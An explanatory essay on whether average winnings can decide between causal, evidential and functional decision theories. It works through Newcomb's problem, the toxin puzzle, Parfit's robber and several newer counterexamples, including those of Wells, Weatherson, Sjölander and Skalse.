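Some people suggested to Lewis that the agent might be certain in advance that she will choose rationally, conclude that there is no million for her to win, and so rationally take both boxes. He replied that someone who is still deliberating is not yet certain what she will do. If she gave one-boxing a probability of zero, the probability of a million given that she one-boxes would be undefined, and EDT would give no verdict.

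One-boxers can therefore still believe that people who foreseeably end up poor have chosen badly, and two-boxers can still deny it. Lewis, a two-boxer, called this a standoff. Terence Horgan, who defended one-boxing, called it a stalemate in 1985.

### Three crates

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015), Hare and Hedden tried to resolve the deadlock with a different problem. Houdini, a perfect predictor, puts money in three crates according to which one he expects a person to choose, and then lets her choose one.

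If he predicted crate A, that crate contains $1,000,000 and crate B contains more. If he predicted crate B, A and B contain the same amount and crate C contains more. If he predicted crate C, all three are empty. People who choose A therefore get $1,000,000, and people who choose C get nothing.

Hare and Hedden argue that a rational follower of CDT who knows herself well will choose C. B is never worse than A and is better if Houdini predicted A, so she is certain that she won't choose A. Since Houdini is never wrong, he did not predict A. C is then never worse than B and is better if he predicted B, so she won't choose B either, which leaves only C.

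In Newcomb's problem, each side can cite a comparison that favours its own choice. In the crates case, the evidential comparison favours A over C by a million dollars. The causal comparison is a tie, because a person who chose C had three empty crates in front of her and would have got nothing whatever she did. Since neither comparison favours C over A, Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate.

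A defender of CDT can reply that a tie is all she needs. The objection works only if choosing C was a mistake, and on the causal reading, the woman with three empty crates didn't make a mistake. The critic must again reject the causal reading for the objection to work. This reply seems correct, although the crates do make CDT harder to like, because someone who chose C gained nothing by it, whereas a two-boxer at least gains $1,000 by taking the second box.

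### Turning the taunt on evidentialists

If average winnings settle which theory is right, they should also settle it when followers of EDT win less. Frank Arntzenius described what he took to be such a case in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. You must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win.

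If he tells a follower of EDT that she will win her bet, she compares a gain of $1 on the Yankees with a gain of $2 on the Red Sox, so she bets on the Red Sox. If he tells her that she will lose, she compares a loss of $2 on the Yankees with a loss of $1 on the Red Sox and again bets on the Red Sox. According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT reasons that her bet has no influence on the game and that the Yankees usually win, so she always bets on the Yankees.

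| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | gains $1 (90% of games) | loses $2 (10% of games) | gains $0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | gains $2 (10% of games) | loses $1 (90% of games) | loses $0.70 |

In *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) use Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe in backwards causation to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts.

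Wells, himself a critic of EDT, agrees in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the example fails, because a follower of EDT never chooses a bet that she expects at the time to do worse. Before the predictor speaks, she expects bets on the Yankees to do better, so she has no reason to bet on the Red Sox. Once he has spoken, she expects a bet on the Red Sox to do better, and she makes it. Among people told that they will win, those who back the Red Sox gain more than those who back the Yankees, and among people told that they will lose, those who back the Red Sox lose less.

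Wells also doubts that followers of CDT would always back the Yankees. If a woman learns that she will lose her bet, and she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must expect the Yankees to lose. According to CDT, she should then switch to the Red Sox. But if she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she must expect them to lose and should switch back.

The first of these replies should make one-boxers uneasy. Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors within each column of the table but worse overall, because they are far more often in the losing column. Likewise, two-boxers do better than one-boxers whether box B is full or empty, but worse overall, because their box B is far more often empty. If evidentialists may divide the bettors into columns before comparing them, two-boxers will want to divide the box-takers by whether box B is full. Evidentialists have to answer that the bettors, unlike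 the box-takers, know which column they are in.

### "Foreseeably worse"

In that answer, whom we may compare a person with depends on what she knows when she chooses. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out Ahmed and Price's version of the taunt, which includes this idea. They argue that because everyone can see that one-boxers get higher average returns, one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing, and CDT therefore commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option.

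In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz objects to the word "foreseeably" when discussing Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed deals with Arntzenius's case there by insisting that an outcome is foreseeable only relative to the agent's evidence at the time. A bettor who already knows that she will win can foresee doing better with the Red Sox. Schwarz accepts this as a technical definition but asks why anyone should judge a decision rule by it. In this sense, an option's foreseeable payoff is its expected payoff, calculated with the probabilities conditional on choosing that option. EDT is the theory that one should maximise that quantity, so this version of the argument for EDT has EDT as a premise.

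A one-boxer could argue from the plain statistics that one-boxing works. Schwarz replies that the same reasoning would also support bad choices. Everyone who flies first class is rich, and most people in economy are comparatively poor, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket in order to become rich. And if plain statistics are enough, Arntzenius's bettors count against EDT after all.

Schwarz holds that two people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same, which in Newcomb's problem includes the contents of box B. Compared this way, two-boxers do better. Ahmed objects that there is no neutral reason to compare people this way. Schwarz agrees, but adds that Ahmed has no neutral reason to group people by their evidence, and that defenders of FDT have none for their method either. He concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments between decision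 rules always beg the question.

### What a two-boxer could count instead

Two-boxers would be taking a drastic step if they denied that rational choice has anything to do with how much people end up with, because their theory is about how to get what one wants. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, looks for a better answer in a dialogue between two game show contestants whose predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica one-boxes and wins a million, while Chloe two-boxes and wins a thousand.

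Chloe first reminds Erica of a contestant called Fred, who played a version of the game with two transparent boxes. Fred saw a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and took only the million. Erica agrees that he was wrong to leave the thousand, even though he ended up richer than she did in that game. She says her case was different because she could see that her box was empty. In her view, two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

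To remove the effects of luck, Erica imagines each of them making the same choice repeatedly. One-boxing brings in $1,000,000 nine times out of ten, or $900,000 on average. Two-boxing brings in $1,000 nine times out of ten and $1,001,000 one time in ten, or $101,000 on average.

Chloe objects that Erica's series of games has more money in it. To equalise their opportunities, she proposes asking how each person's choice would have done in the other's series. Two-boxing averages $1,000 more in both. In Chloe's series, where box B is full 10% of the time, she averaged $101,000 by two-boxing, and one-boxing would have averaged $100,000. In Erica's series, where box B is full 90% of the time, Erica averaged $900,000 by one-boxing, and two-boxing would have averaged $901,000.

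Erica then describes a game with a black door and a white door. The predictor left $100 behind whichever door he expected the contestant not to open, and he is right 80% of the time. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door on the same occasions. The same is true with the doors swapped, so both choices are irrational by Chloe's test.

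Chloe tries to get around this by considering strategies that choose a door at random. If she is equally likely to open either door, the money is behind each door half the time, and she calculates that she would average $50 and that no other strategy would do better. But the contestants aren't allowed to use coins or dice, and the predictor can foresee which door she will pick each time. Her actual average is still $20, not the $50 she would average if nobody could predict her choices.

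So Chloe considers judging strategies as if she were unpredictable. A game with two envelopes shows why this fails. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take Y and nothing otherwise. His predictions are right 90% of the time. Chloe's proposal has her take X seven times out of eight, which earns her $11.25 on average, while taking Y every time earns $20. Erica can ask why Chloe isn't rich, and this time Chloe admits that she would have done better in her own series by always taking Y.

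Chloe's last proposal drops the requirement of equal opportunities. Each person may play her own series, but one should measure how much wealth her choices create rather than how much she ends up with. The wealth an option creates is what it earns on average minus what the other option would have earned on the same occasions.

| Choice | Average winnings | What the other option would have earned | Wealth created |
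|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Two-boxing | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Black door (or white) | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

On this proposal, an option is irrational if the alternative creates more wealth or destroys less. Both doors are now permissible, because a contestant loses an average of $60 whichever door they choose. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem also counts as rational. Chloe compares Erica to an heir, because we can learn little about how well an heir invests from the size of his fortune.

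Erica replies that she gave up the thousand to get a series full of millions. Chloe points out that the predictor could have made all his predictions before the first game, so that the millions were already there. Erica accepts that she didn't cause them to be there, but thinks she deserves the credit anyway, because leaving the thousand behind was evidence that they were there. They are again disagreeing over the two readings of "makes a difference", and neither persuades the other.

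The envelopes also show a drawback of Chloe's measure. She has to recommend X, which earns $10 on average, over Y, which earns $20. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that she took all the money available. Someone who takes X can't say this, because she usually opens an empty envelope and leaves $20 behind. She can only say that people who take Y usually leave $100 behind.

### Giving everyone the same opportunities

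Wells agrees with Chloe that one-boxers owe their wealth to their opportunities. He compares Newcomb's problem to a game in which an observer looks at each player and fills the opaque box only for those with blue eyes. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they have whatever neural property the scan detects. A one-boxer can answer that she knows her eye colour before she chooses, but learns something about her brain from her choice.

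Wells leaves the analogy there and looks for a problem in which opportunities are equal and the theories still disagree. He begins with a simple gamble. A fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000 on average. Here nobody would doubt that those who pay are poorer because they choose badly.

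He then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether you will pay for it. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects you to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it contains the bill and he expects you to pay, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses a separate coin to decide. You can look at the light before you choose, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

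Assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. These are the expected values that a follower of EDT assigns to the two options after looking:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and he would have left the light on only if the box contained the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000 by paying. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill. When the light is off, she is certain to get the bill if she takes the box for free, but has a one-in-three chance of the cheque if she pays. She therefore pays $3,000 whether the light is on or off, although she could have had the box for free.

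She can foresee all this before she looks, and she wants to prevent it. At that point, she values paying for the box at −$2,000 and taking it for free at $1,000. So she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice, because a fair coin filled both women's boxes and only their decisions can explain why one is poorer.

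His problem has an important advantage over Newcomb's because, before anyone sees the light, a person's choice neither causes what is in the box nor is evidence about it. So on either reading of the fairness condition, the contents of the box don't prevent us from comparing the two women.

One objection is that the follower of EDT ends up poorer only because she cannot commit herself in advance to taking the box for free. If she could, she would do so and end up as rich as her rival. Wells replies that the follower of CDT cannot commit herself either and still does better, so that inability cannot explain the difference between them.

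Arif Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that the example yields four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. His central complaint, as Weatherson reports it, is that the two women face different choices when they decide about the fee. One knows that she will follow EDT when she sees the light, and the other knows that she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen next.

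The complaint has some merit, because what a person will do later is part of her circumstances now, and it differs between the two women before either acts. But it is hard for one-boxers to make this complaint consistently. Weatherson points out that followers of CDT and EDT also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, because one expects an empty box and the other a full one. If having different evidence makes a comparison unfair, the original taunt was unfair too.

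### A case with matching evidence

Weatherson also offers his own example, designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. A demon predicts, almost infallibly, what a chooser would announce for each result of a fair coin toss. The chooser then sees how the coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". The demon, who cannot see the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. If the announcement gives him no information about the coin, or is one he did not predict, he guesses at random. The chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

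| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone announces Up. The theories disagree only about what to announce if it lands tails. A follower of EDT who announces Down can expect the demon to have predicted it, so he guesses tails and she gets 44. If she announces Up, she can expect him to have predicted Up for both results, so he guesses at random and she gets 34 on average. She therefore announces Down. But her announcements reveal to the demon how the coin landed, so she gets only 40 when it lands heads. Over many games she averages 42.

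Versions of CDT differ over what to do after tails, so Weatherson picks the one that Gallow defends. In a choice like this, it agrees with Chloe's final proposal. Announcing Up when the demon expects Up earns 34, which is 12 more than the 22 that Down would have earned. Announcing Down when he expects Down earns 44, which is only 4 more than the 40 that Up would have earned. A follower of this theory announces Up whatever the coin shows, so the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and she averages 127.

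When the coin lands tails, the two choosers have the same evidence. Each knows that she would have announced Up after heads, and that the demon knows it too. The follower of EDT still ends up much poorer.

Weatherson thinks that evidentialists cannot coherently use the taunt, but he does not conclude that EDT is false. He shows how odd the taunt's results are by varying the payoff of 400. Changing that payoff affects neither theory's advice as long as it stays above zero. But the follower of EDT has the higher average if the payoff is below 60, and the follower of Gallow's theory does if it is above 60. Which of them is richer therefore depends on a prize for heads, where they agree, and not on anything either considers after tails, where they disagree.

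Weatherson says this is because the averages measure which theory a person would have been best off adopting at the outset. But followers of EDT and of Gallow's theory consider only what can still happen from the point at which they choose. He leaves open whether philosophers who reject that way of choosing, such as Levinstein and Soares, may use the taunt.

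## Deciding what to score: the act, the rule or the person who follows it

Average winnings may show which theory a person would have done best to adopt at the outset without showing what she should do now. A theory whose followers win a lot may still recommend acts that cost them money, so anyone testing decision theories has to decide whether to score the act, the rule or the person who follows it.

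A tester can score a single act by how much better or worse off it leaves the agent in her situation. The tester can instead score a general rule by the combined results of all the choices it recommends. A third option is to score being someone who follows the rule, which includes effects that don't come from the recommended choices, such as how much the rule makes the agent worry.

### The toxin puzzle

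A puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983 shows how these scores can differ. In the version given in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at discerning people's intentions, so you have little hope of fooling him. By eight o'clock the money is either in your account or not, and drinking the toxin makes no difference to that.

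Suppose that a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $5,000. The act of drinking then scores −$5,000, and refusing scores nothing.

The forward-looking rule is always to do whatever will be best from now on. If you follow it and know that you do, you cannot sincerely intend to drink, because you know you will refuse in the morning, so you get neither the money nor the illness. The intention-keeping rule is to form and carry out an intention whenever doing both would leave you better off than never forming it. This rule covers both the evening's choice and the morning's. If you follow it, you get a million dollars and a day's illness, for a net value of $995,000.

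We can separate the rule from the person by also supposing that people who live by the intention-keeping rule worry so much about what they might commit themselves to that the worry is as bad for them as losing $1,500,000. The choices the rule recommends are as profitable as before, but it is now bad to be someone who follows it.

| What the test scores | Intention-keeping | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|
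| The act at eight in the morning | −$5,000 | $0 |
| The rule | $995,000 | $0 |
| Being someone who follows the rule | −$505,000 | $0 |

Newcomb's problem resembles the puzzle but doesn't raise the worry. Taking both boxes gains a person $1,000, but being someone who takes both usually costs her $1 million.

### Gauthier's defence of drinking

Gauthier holds that drinking the toxin is rational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if a person can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. On this view, an act is rational if it results from a rational disposition.

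Gauthier often illustrates his view with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone, but the neighbour will help only if she expects help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has had her help, returning it would only leave him worse off. If he always does whatever is best for him from then on, he won't return it. She can foresee this, so they each harvest alone.

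The farmer would do better if he could sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return her help. He can't do so while believing that he will have good reason to break his word. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible. Its benefits include those of the acts it makes possible, such as giving the assurance, as well as those of the acts it recommends. On this view, returning the neighbour's help is rational even though the farmer knows he would be better off leaving for Florida.

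Gauthier defends drinking the toxin by comparing two ways to earn the million. One is to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer that releases the toxin into your mouth at eight. He argues that this would be worth doing if the scholar accepted it as proof of your intention, and that simply deciding to drink earns the same million without the unpleasant night. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

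An objector can agree that it is rational to decide to drink and still call the drinking irrational. On this view, you would do well to make yourself irrational for the occasion. Gauthier accepts that this position is consistent, but he considers it a defect that a rational person would have to make herself irrational to get what she wants, and he prefers an account that doesn't require it.

Gauthier also rejects a comparison with belief that makes the objector's position attractive. A belief can be useful and still irrational, because its truth does not depend on how people form it, and truth is a standard for beliefs. He denies that individual acts have an independent standard of this kind.

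By 1994 Gauthier held that a person should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, because she is ill for a day but has the million. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone usually does not, although in 1984 he had defended doing so.

### Parfit's armed robber

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) returns to his main example, which he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber is now less likely to kill anyone, because he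 can see that threats are pointless and that the man is in no state to call the police. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

Parfit says taking the drug was rational but burning the manuscripts is not. On Gauthier's view, the burning is rational too, because it results from the best disposition for the man to have at the time. Gauthier replies that the crazy acts are useful, since they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore adds that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts achieve nothing, though they still result from a useful disposition. The wording Gauthier used in 1994 does not obviously help Gauthier, because deliberating insanely is the most useful way for this man to deliberate until the robber leaves.

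In another of Parfit's examples, two people who can read each other's intentions are on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the threatener then says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later said that nobody need stick to a disposition that has turned out to make his life worse. Parfit responds by supposing that the disposition had saved the man's life some time ago, so that acquiring it was beneficial overall, and that a rescue party has just landed. Parfit says it would still be irrational to die over a coconut.

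Gauthier could retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still benefits you. Parfit points out that this would undermine Gauthier's case for keeping agreements, because being trustworthy often benefits people when they negotiate an agreement but not when they have to keep it. Gauthier would also have to give up his verdict on the toxin, because at eight in the morning a disposition to drink no longer benefits you. Likewise, a disposition to one-box no longer benefits you after the predictor has left.

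Parfit also attacks the argument that we should believe Gauthier's view because we would do better if we believed it. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody can act rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The belief would then be useful but still false.

If Parfit is right, CDT can be correct about which act is rational even if its followers are predictably poorer than one-boxers. A follower of CDT who heard about the game before the predictor examined her could agree that she should turn herself into a one-boxer, if she knew how, and still hold that the later act of one-boxing would be irrational.

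The robber case is a convincing counterexample to the general principle that acts are rational whenever they result from a useful disposition. It less clearly counts against the rationality of drinking the toxin, because someone who drinks it is carrying out a plan that served her aims, while the drugged man is frustrating his own. A defender of Gauthier could restrict the principle to acts that carry out such plans, although the man with the coconut was also following one.

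### Greene's case for success

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) argues that decision theorists should judge theories by their results. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who finds out what a treatment does without having to decide what counts as a disease. The agent's values determine what counts as a good result, and the theorist works out which choices or theories produce it.

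Every experiment needs an independent variable, which the experimenter changes to see what else changes. In Newcomb's problem, if we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always adds $1,000. But if we vary the theory that people follow and let the prediction respond, followers of theories that recommend one-boxing do better. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about causation, and even about how to define expected utility, and still disagree about what to vary.

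Greene prefers to vary the theory when judging how rational people's choices are. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep someone from her goals, and he finds it odd to count her rationality as another obstacle. If people have the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, those who tend to do best should count as the most rational.

Greene's experiments are thought experiments with idealised agents, whose credences match the objective chances and who have unlimited capacity to calculate. He also excludes problems that reward or punish people simply for the theory they hold. One can then deduce each theory's average result from the description of the problem.

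EDT does not win by this standard. When Newcomb's boxes are both transparent, followers of EDT take both, as followers of CDT do, so an accurate predictor usually leaves them only a thousand dollars. Followers of a theory that recommends leaving the thousand in this case usually get a million. EDT also does worse than CDT in the smoking lesion problem, since following a theory that permits smoking does not give anyone the lesion. Greene wants a theory that recommends one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem.

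He finds that existing theories fall short. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans that were best when she made them. But in the usual story she first hears of the prediction when she is offered the boxes, so she has no plan to stick to and takes both.

Under Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory, an agent should follow the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. Suppose the prediction takes place at noon on 1 July 2017. If strategies are judged by what they cause, the best one depends on whether that moment has passed, and it is hard to say what someone with no evidence would believe about the date. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might solve this problem.

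His standard also does not support one-boxing in every case. If the predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, her theory cannot have influenced it. Greene says that comparing people's winnings would then test whatever produced them rather than how rationally they choose.

Parfit thinks any good theory should accept that people sometimes do better by being irrational. Greene disagrees, replying that the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't reward irrationality, because he pays people for predicted one-boxing, whatever their reasons. This is true, but a two-boxer can agree and still say that one-boxing is the wrong act. Greene himself says that someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational people end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

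### Making everyone follow the same theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. He proposes defining it from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could use education or regulation to make everyone follow the same theory. The score of a theory *d* is the average utility people would have if everyone were made to follow *d*, written E(U(*d*)).

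This can differ from the average among people who already follow *d*, because they may have been luckier to begin with. Sjölander's measure compares the same population under different theories, so it avoids unfair comparisons like the one between black-haired and blonde button-pressers.

To apply it to Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let *q*(*d*) be the probability that the predictor expects a person to two-box if everyone follows theory *d*. He leaves the large prize with probability 1 − *q*(*d*). Followers of CDT also collect the small prize, and followers of EDT do not, assuming that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. The scores are therefore

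E(U(CDT)) = *x* + *z*(1 − *q*(CDT))

E(U(EDT)) = *z*(1 − *q*(EDT)).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = *x* − *z*(*q*(CDT) − *q*(EDT)).

Sjölander writes Δ for *q*(CDT) − *q*(EDT), the effect of people's theory on the prediction. CDT scores higher when *x* − *z*Δ is above zero, which means Δ is less than *x*/*z*. With the usual prizes of $1,000 for *x* and $1,000,000 for *z*, *x*/*z* is 0.001. The table applies the formula to three invented predictors.

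| How the predictor works | *q*(CDT) | *q*(EDT) | Δ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects people's theories with 99% accuracy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | EDT, by $979,000 |
| Detects a faint trace of people's theories | 0.502 | 0.5 | 0.002 | EDT, by $1,000 |
| Uses only age, sex and education | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | CDT, by $1,000 |

The last predictor can still be right about most people as things stand. Suppose he bases his predictions on education, and educated people usually one-box while others usually two-box. One-boxing is then strong evidence that the large prize is there, so EDT recommends it. But making everyone follow EDT would not change anybody's education, so the predictions would stay the same. Everyone would give up $1,000 for nothing, much like people who abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

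Whether Sjölander's measure favours EDT or CDT depends on how the predictor works, which the usual story doesn't specify. An effect of only 0.1% on the prediction makes the two theories score equally.

Sjölander notes that a theory that tells people to choose at random might beat both. Suppose the probability of a two-boxing prediction is the square of the probability with which people two-box. The best theory then tells them to two-box with probability 1 in 2,000, which earns them an average of 25 cents more than always one-boxing.

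### Personal decision theory

Sjölander also proposes a theory of his own, "personal decision theory". He defines CDT as choosing the act that would have the best average result if everyone in the population did it, and EDT as choosing the act whose doers have the best average result. Followers of personal decision theory instead choose the act that they expect to be best for themselves. He proves that this theory scores at least as high as any other under two assumptions:

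- Correct beliefs: followers of each theory are right about the quantities that their theory tells them to compare.
- No direct effect: a person's theory affects her utility only through the act she chooses.

If there is no direct effect, a theory's score is the average utility of the acts that people choose when they follow it. Followers of personal decision theory know which act is best for them and choose it. Nobody can do better under another theory, so no other theory can have a higher average.

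Suppose 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and the other 40% the reverse. Smoking is better on average, so followers of CDT, as Sjölander defines it, all smoke and average 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory each do what gives them more utility, so they average 1.

As Sjölander says, the assumption of no direct effect fails in Newcomb's problem if people's theories influence the prediction. A person's theory then affects her winnings through what the predictor leaves in the box as well as through her choice. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing, like CDT, so if the two theories' followers are equally predictable, it also loses to EDT whenever Δ is above 0.001. The assumption in effect rules out any difference between scoring people's acts and scoring people as followers of a theory, so the theorem cannot help with problems that depend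 on that difference.

The assumption of correct beliefs holds the theories to the same standard of accuracy but gives their followers very unequal information. Followers of CDT and EDT know only averages for the population, while followers of personal decision theory know exactly what each act would bring them. In Newcomb's problem this amounts to knowing whether the large prize is there, although Sjölander also says that the agent is unaware of the prediction. (His result for that problem doesn't depend on this, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way.)

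If followers of CDT in the smoking example also knew which group they belonged to, they too could average 1. The usual versions of CDT allow them to use this knowledge, because those versions rely on the agent's own credences, including those about herself. Sjölander suspects that some authors have understood CDT in this personal way. His theorem therefore shows the value of knowing more about one's own case, not that personal decision theory is a better rule than CDT for people with the same information.

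He also proves that CDT scores at least as high as EDT under the same assumptions. The objection is weaker there, because followers of both theories know only population averages.

### Can winning choose the standard?

Sjölander grants that the right measure depends on one's viewpoint. A person deciding only for herself might not care what would happen if everyone reasoned as she does. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that appeals to good performance always need some further principle of this kind. They consider four possible meanings of "winning".

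It could mean avoiding the sure losses that exploitability arguments rely on. But people with very different beliefs can all avoid such losses, even some who do not assign precise probabilities, so this standard rules out very little.

It could mean using a method whose results approach the best possible over unlimited trials. This is of little use to people who cannot observe the outcomes they care about or who may get only one chance.

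"Winning" could also mean doing what has worked in the past. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that past success is a good guide only if similar mechanisms are at work in the new case. For example, gut feeling may be good for judging people's characters but bad for predicting the stock market. To decide which mechanisms apply, a person needs principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. If she defends those principles by their past success, she has to explain why that success should continue, and any appeal to past success in her explanation raises the same question again.

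Finally, some people seem to say that a theory wins when its recommendations look right to them. That standard appeals to intuition and has nothing to do with results. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people must accept some principles for reasons other than the principles' success.

Defenders of success can best reply by using Greene's method to make a narrower claim. In a fully described problem, the agent's values determine what counts as a good result, and the description gives the probability of each result. We can then work out what one-boxers and two-boxers win on average without using Occam's razor. CDT, EDT and FDT can all start from the same beliefs and values, so we can compare them even without a neutral way to choose beliefs.

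This reply answers much of the objection, but the defender still has to choose how much weight to give each problem and whether to vary acts or theories. Another experiment could not settle what to vary, because its result would depend on what it varied. She therefore needs at least one principle that she does not defend by its success, such as Greene's view that rationality should not be a hindrance, which Parfit would reject.

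## Checking whether any theory could pass

If no theory could pass a test, failing it is no reason to reject one theory rather than another. So whatever a tester decides to score, she must also check that some theory could meet her standard. Skalse argues that no theory can meet the strictest standard, which is zero regret in every problem. For any theory, he describes an apparently fair problem in which its followers end up worse off than a rival's followers.

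### A problem built around a theory

Every decision theory X has a corresponding X-problem. You may take either of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this very choice, and contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it. You know all of this.

There are three things X could permit, and in each case some rival theory does better.

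| What X permits | In the opaque box | X's followers get | A rival that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | nothing | $0 | takes the transparent box and gets $1,000 |
| Either box | nothing | $0 or $1,000 | always takes the transparent box and gets $1,000 |

If X permits either box, a follower who happens to take the transparent one does as well as anybody. (Skalse says she could do so by always taking the opaque box, which would contain $2,000, but his own set-up makes that box empty.) But X doesn't require her to take the transparent box, so following X doesn't guarantee her the $1,000. If X is amended to require the transparent box, the amended theory faces its own version of the problem, in which the opaque box is full.

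The argument assumes that X always permits at least one option. Jeffrey's ratificationism does not, because it permits only options that still look best once you suppose you have chosen them, and in some problems no option does. Skalse does not count such a theory as satisfactory. Lexical ratificationism, a refinement that Andy Egan discusses, always permits at least one option, so the argument applies to it.

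When X is EDT, a follower of EDT reasons that taking the opaque box would be evidence that EDT permits taking it, and hence that it is empty. She takes the $1,000. In the FDT-problem, a follower of FDT supposes that her decision procedure returns "opaque", sees that the box would then be empty, and also takes the $1,000. In both problems the opaque box holds $2,000. A follower of CDT who works out what the other theory permits will take the opaque box, so CDT does better than EDT or FDT by $1,000 in each problem.

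CDT loses in the CDT-problem. Its advice depends on a person's beliefs, so Skalse lets the contents of the opaque box depend on what CDT permits for someone with her beliefs. Let *p* be her credence that the box is full. Taking it has an expected value of $2,000 × *p*, so CDT permits taking it if *p* is at least 0.5, in which case the box is empty, and forbids taking it if *p* is below 0.5, in which case the box is full. Further thought can't help her, because any belief that would lead her to take the box also guarantees that it is empty. A defender of CDT could object that a perfect reasoner would find no stable belief about the box and so could never be in this position, but that would excuse CDT only for perfect reasoners.

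### The best recommendation can still lose

X's followers never get more than $1,000, whatever X permits. If X permits only the transparent box, it has therefore done as well for its followers as it could. It still loses to a rival that permits taking the other box, because the $2,000 is in that box only as long as X forbids taking it.

To find out whether X made the best recommendation for its followers, we have to imagine X recommending something else and change the contents of the box to match. But we check whether a rival did better by leaving X and the box as they are and looking at what other people take. Zero regret requires that no rival does better, and the X-problem shows that no theory can guarantee this.

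If the test allows prizes of any size, no theory that gives definite advice can have bounded regret either, because its shortfall grows with the prizes. Minimax regret then can't rank these theories, since the regret of each is unlimited. The effect on non-dominance depends on which other problems the test includes.

### Calling the problem unfair

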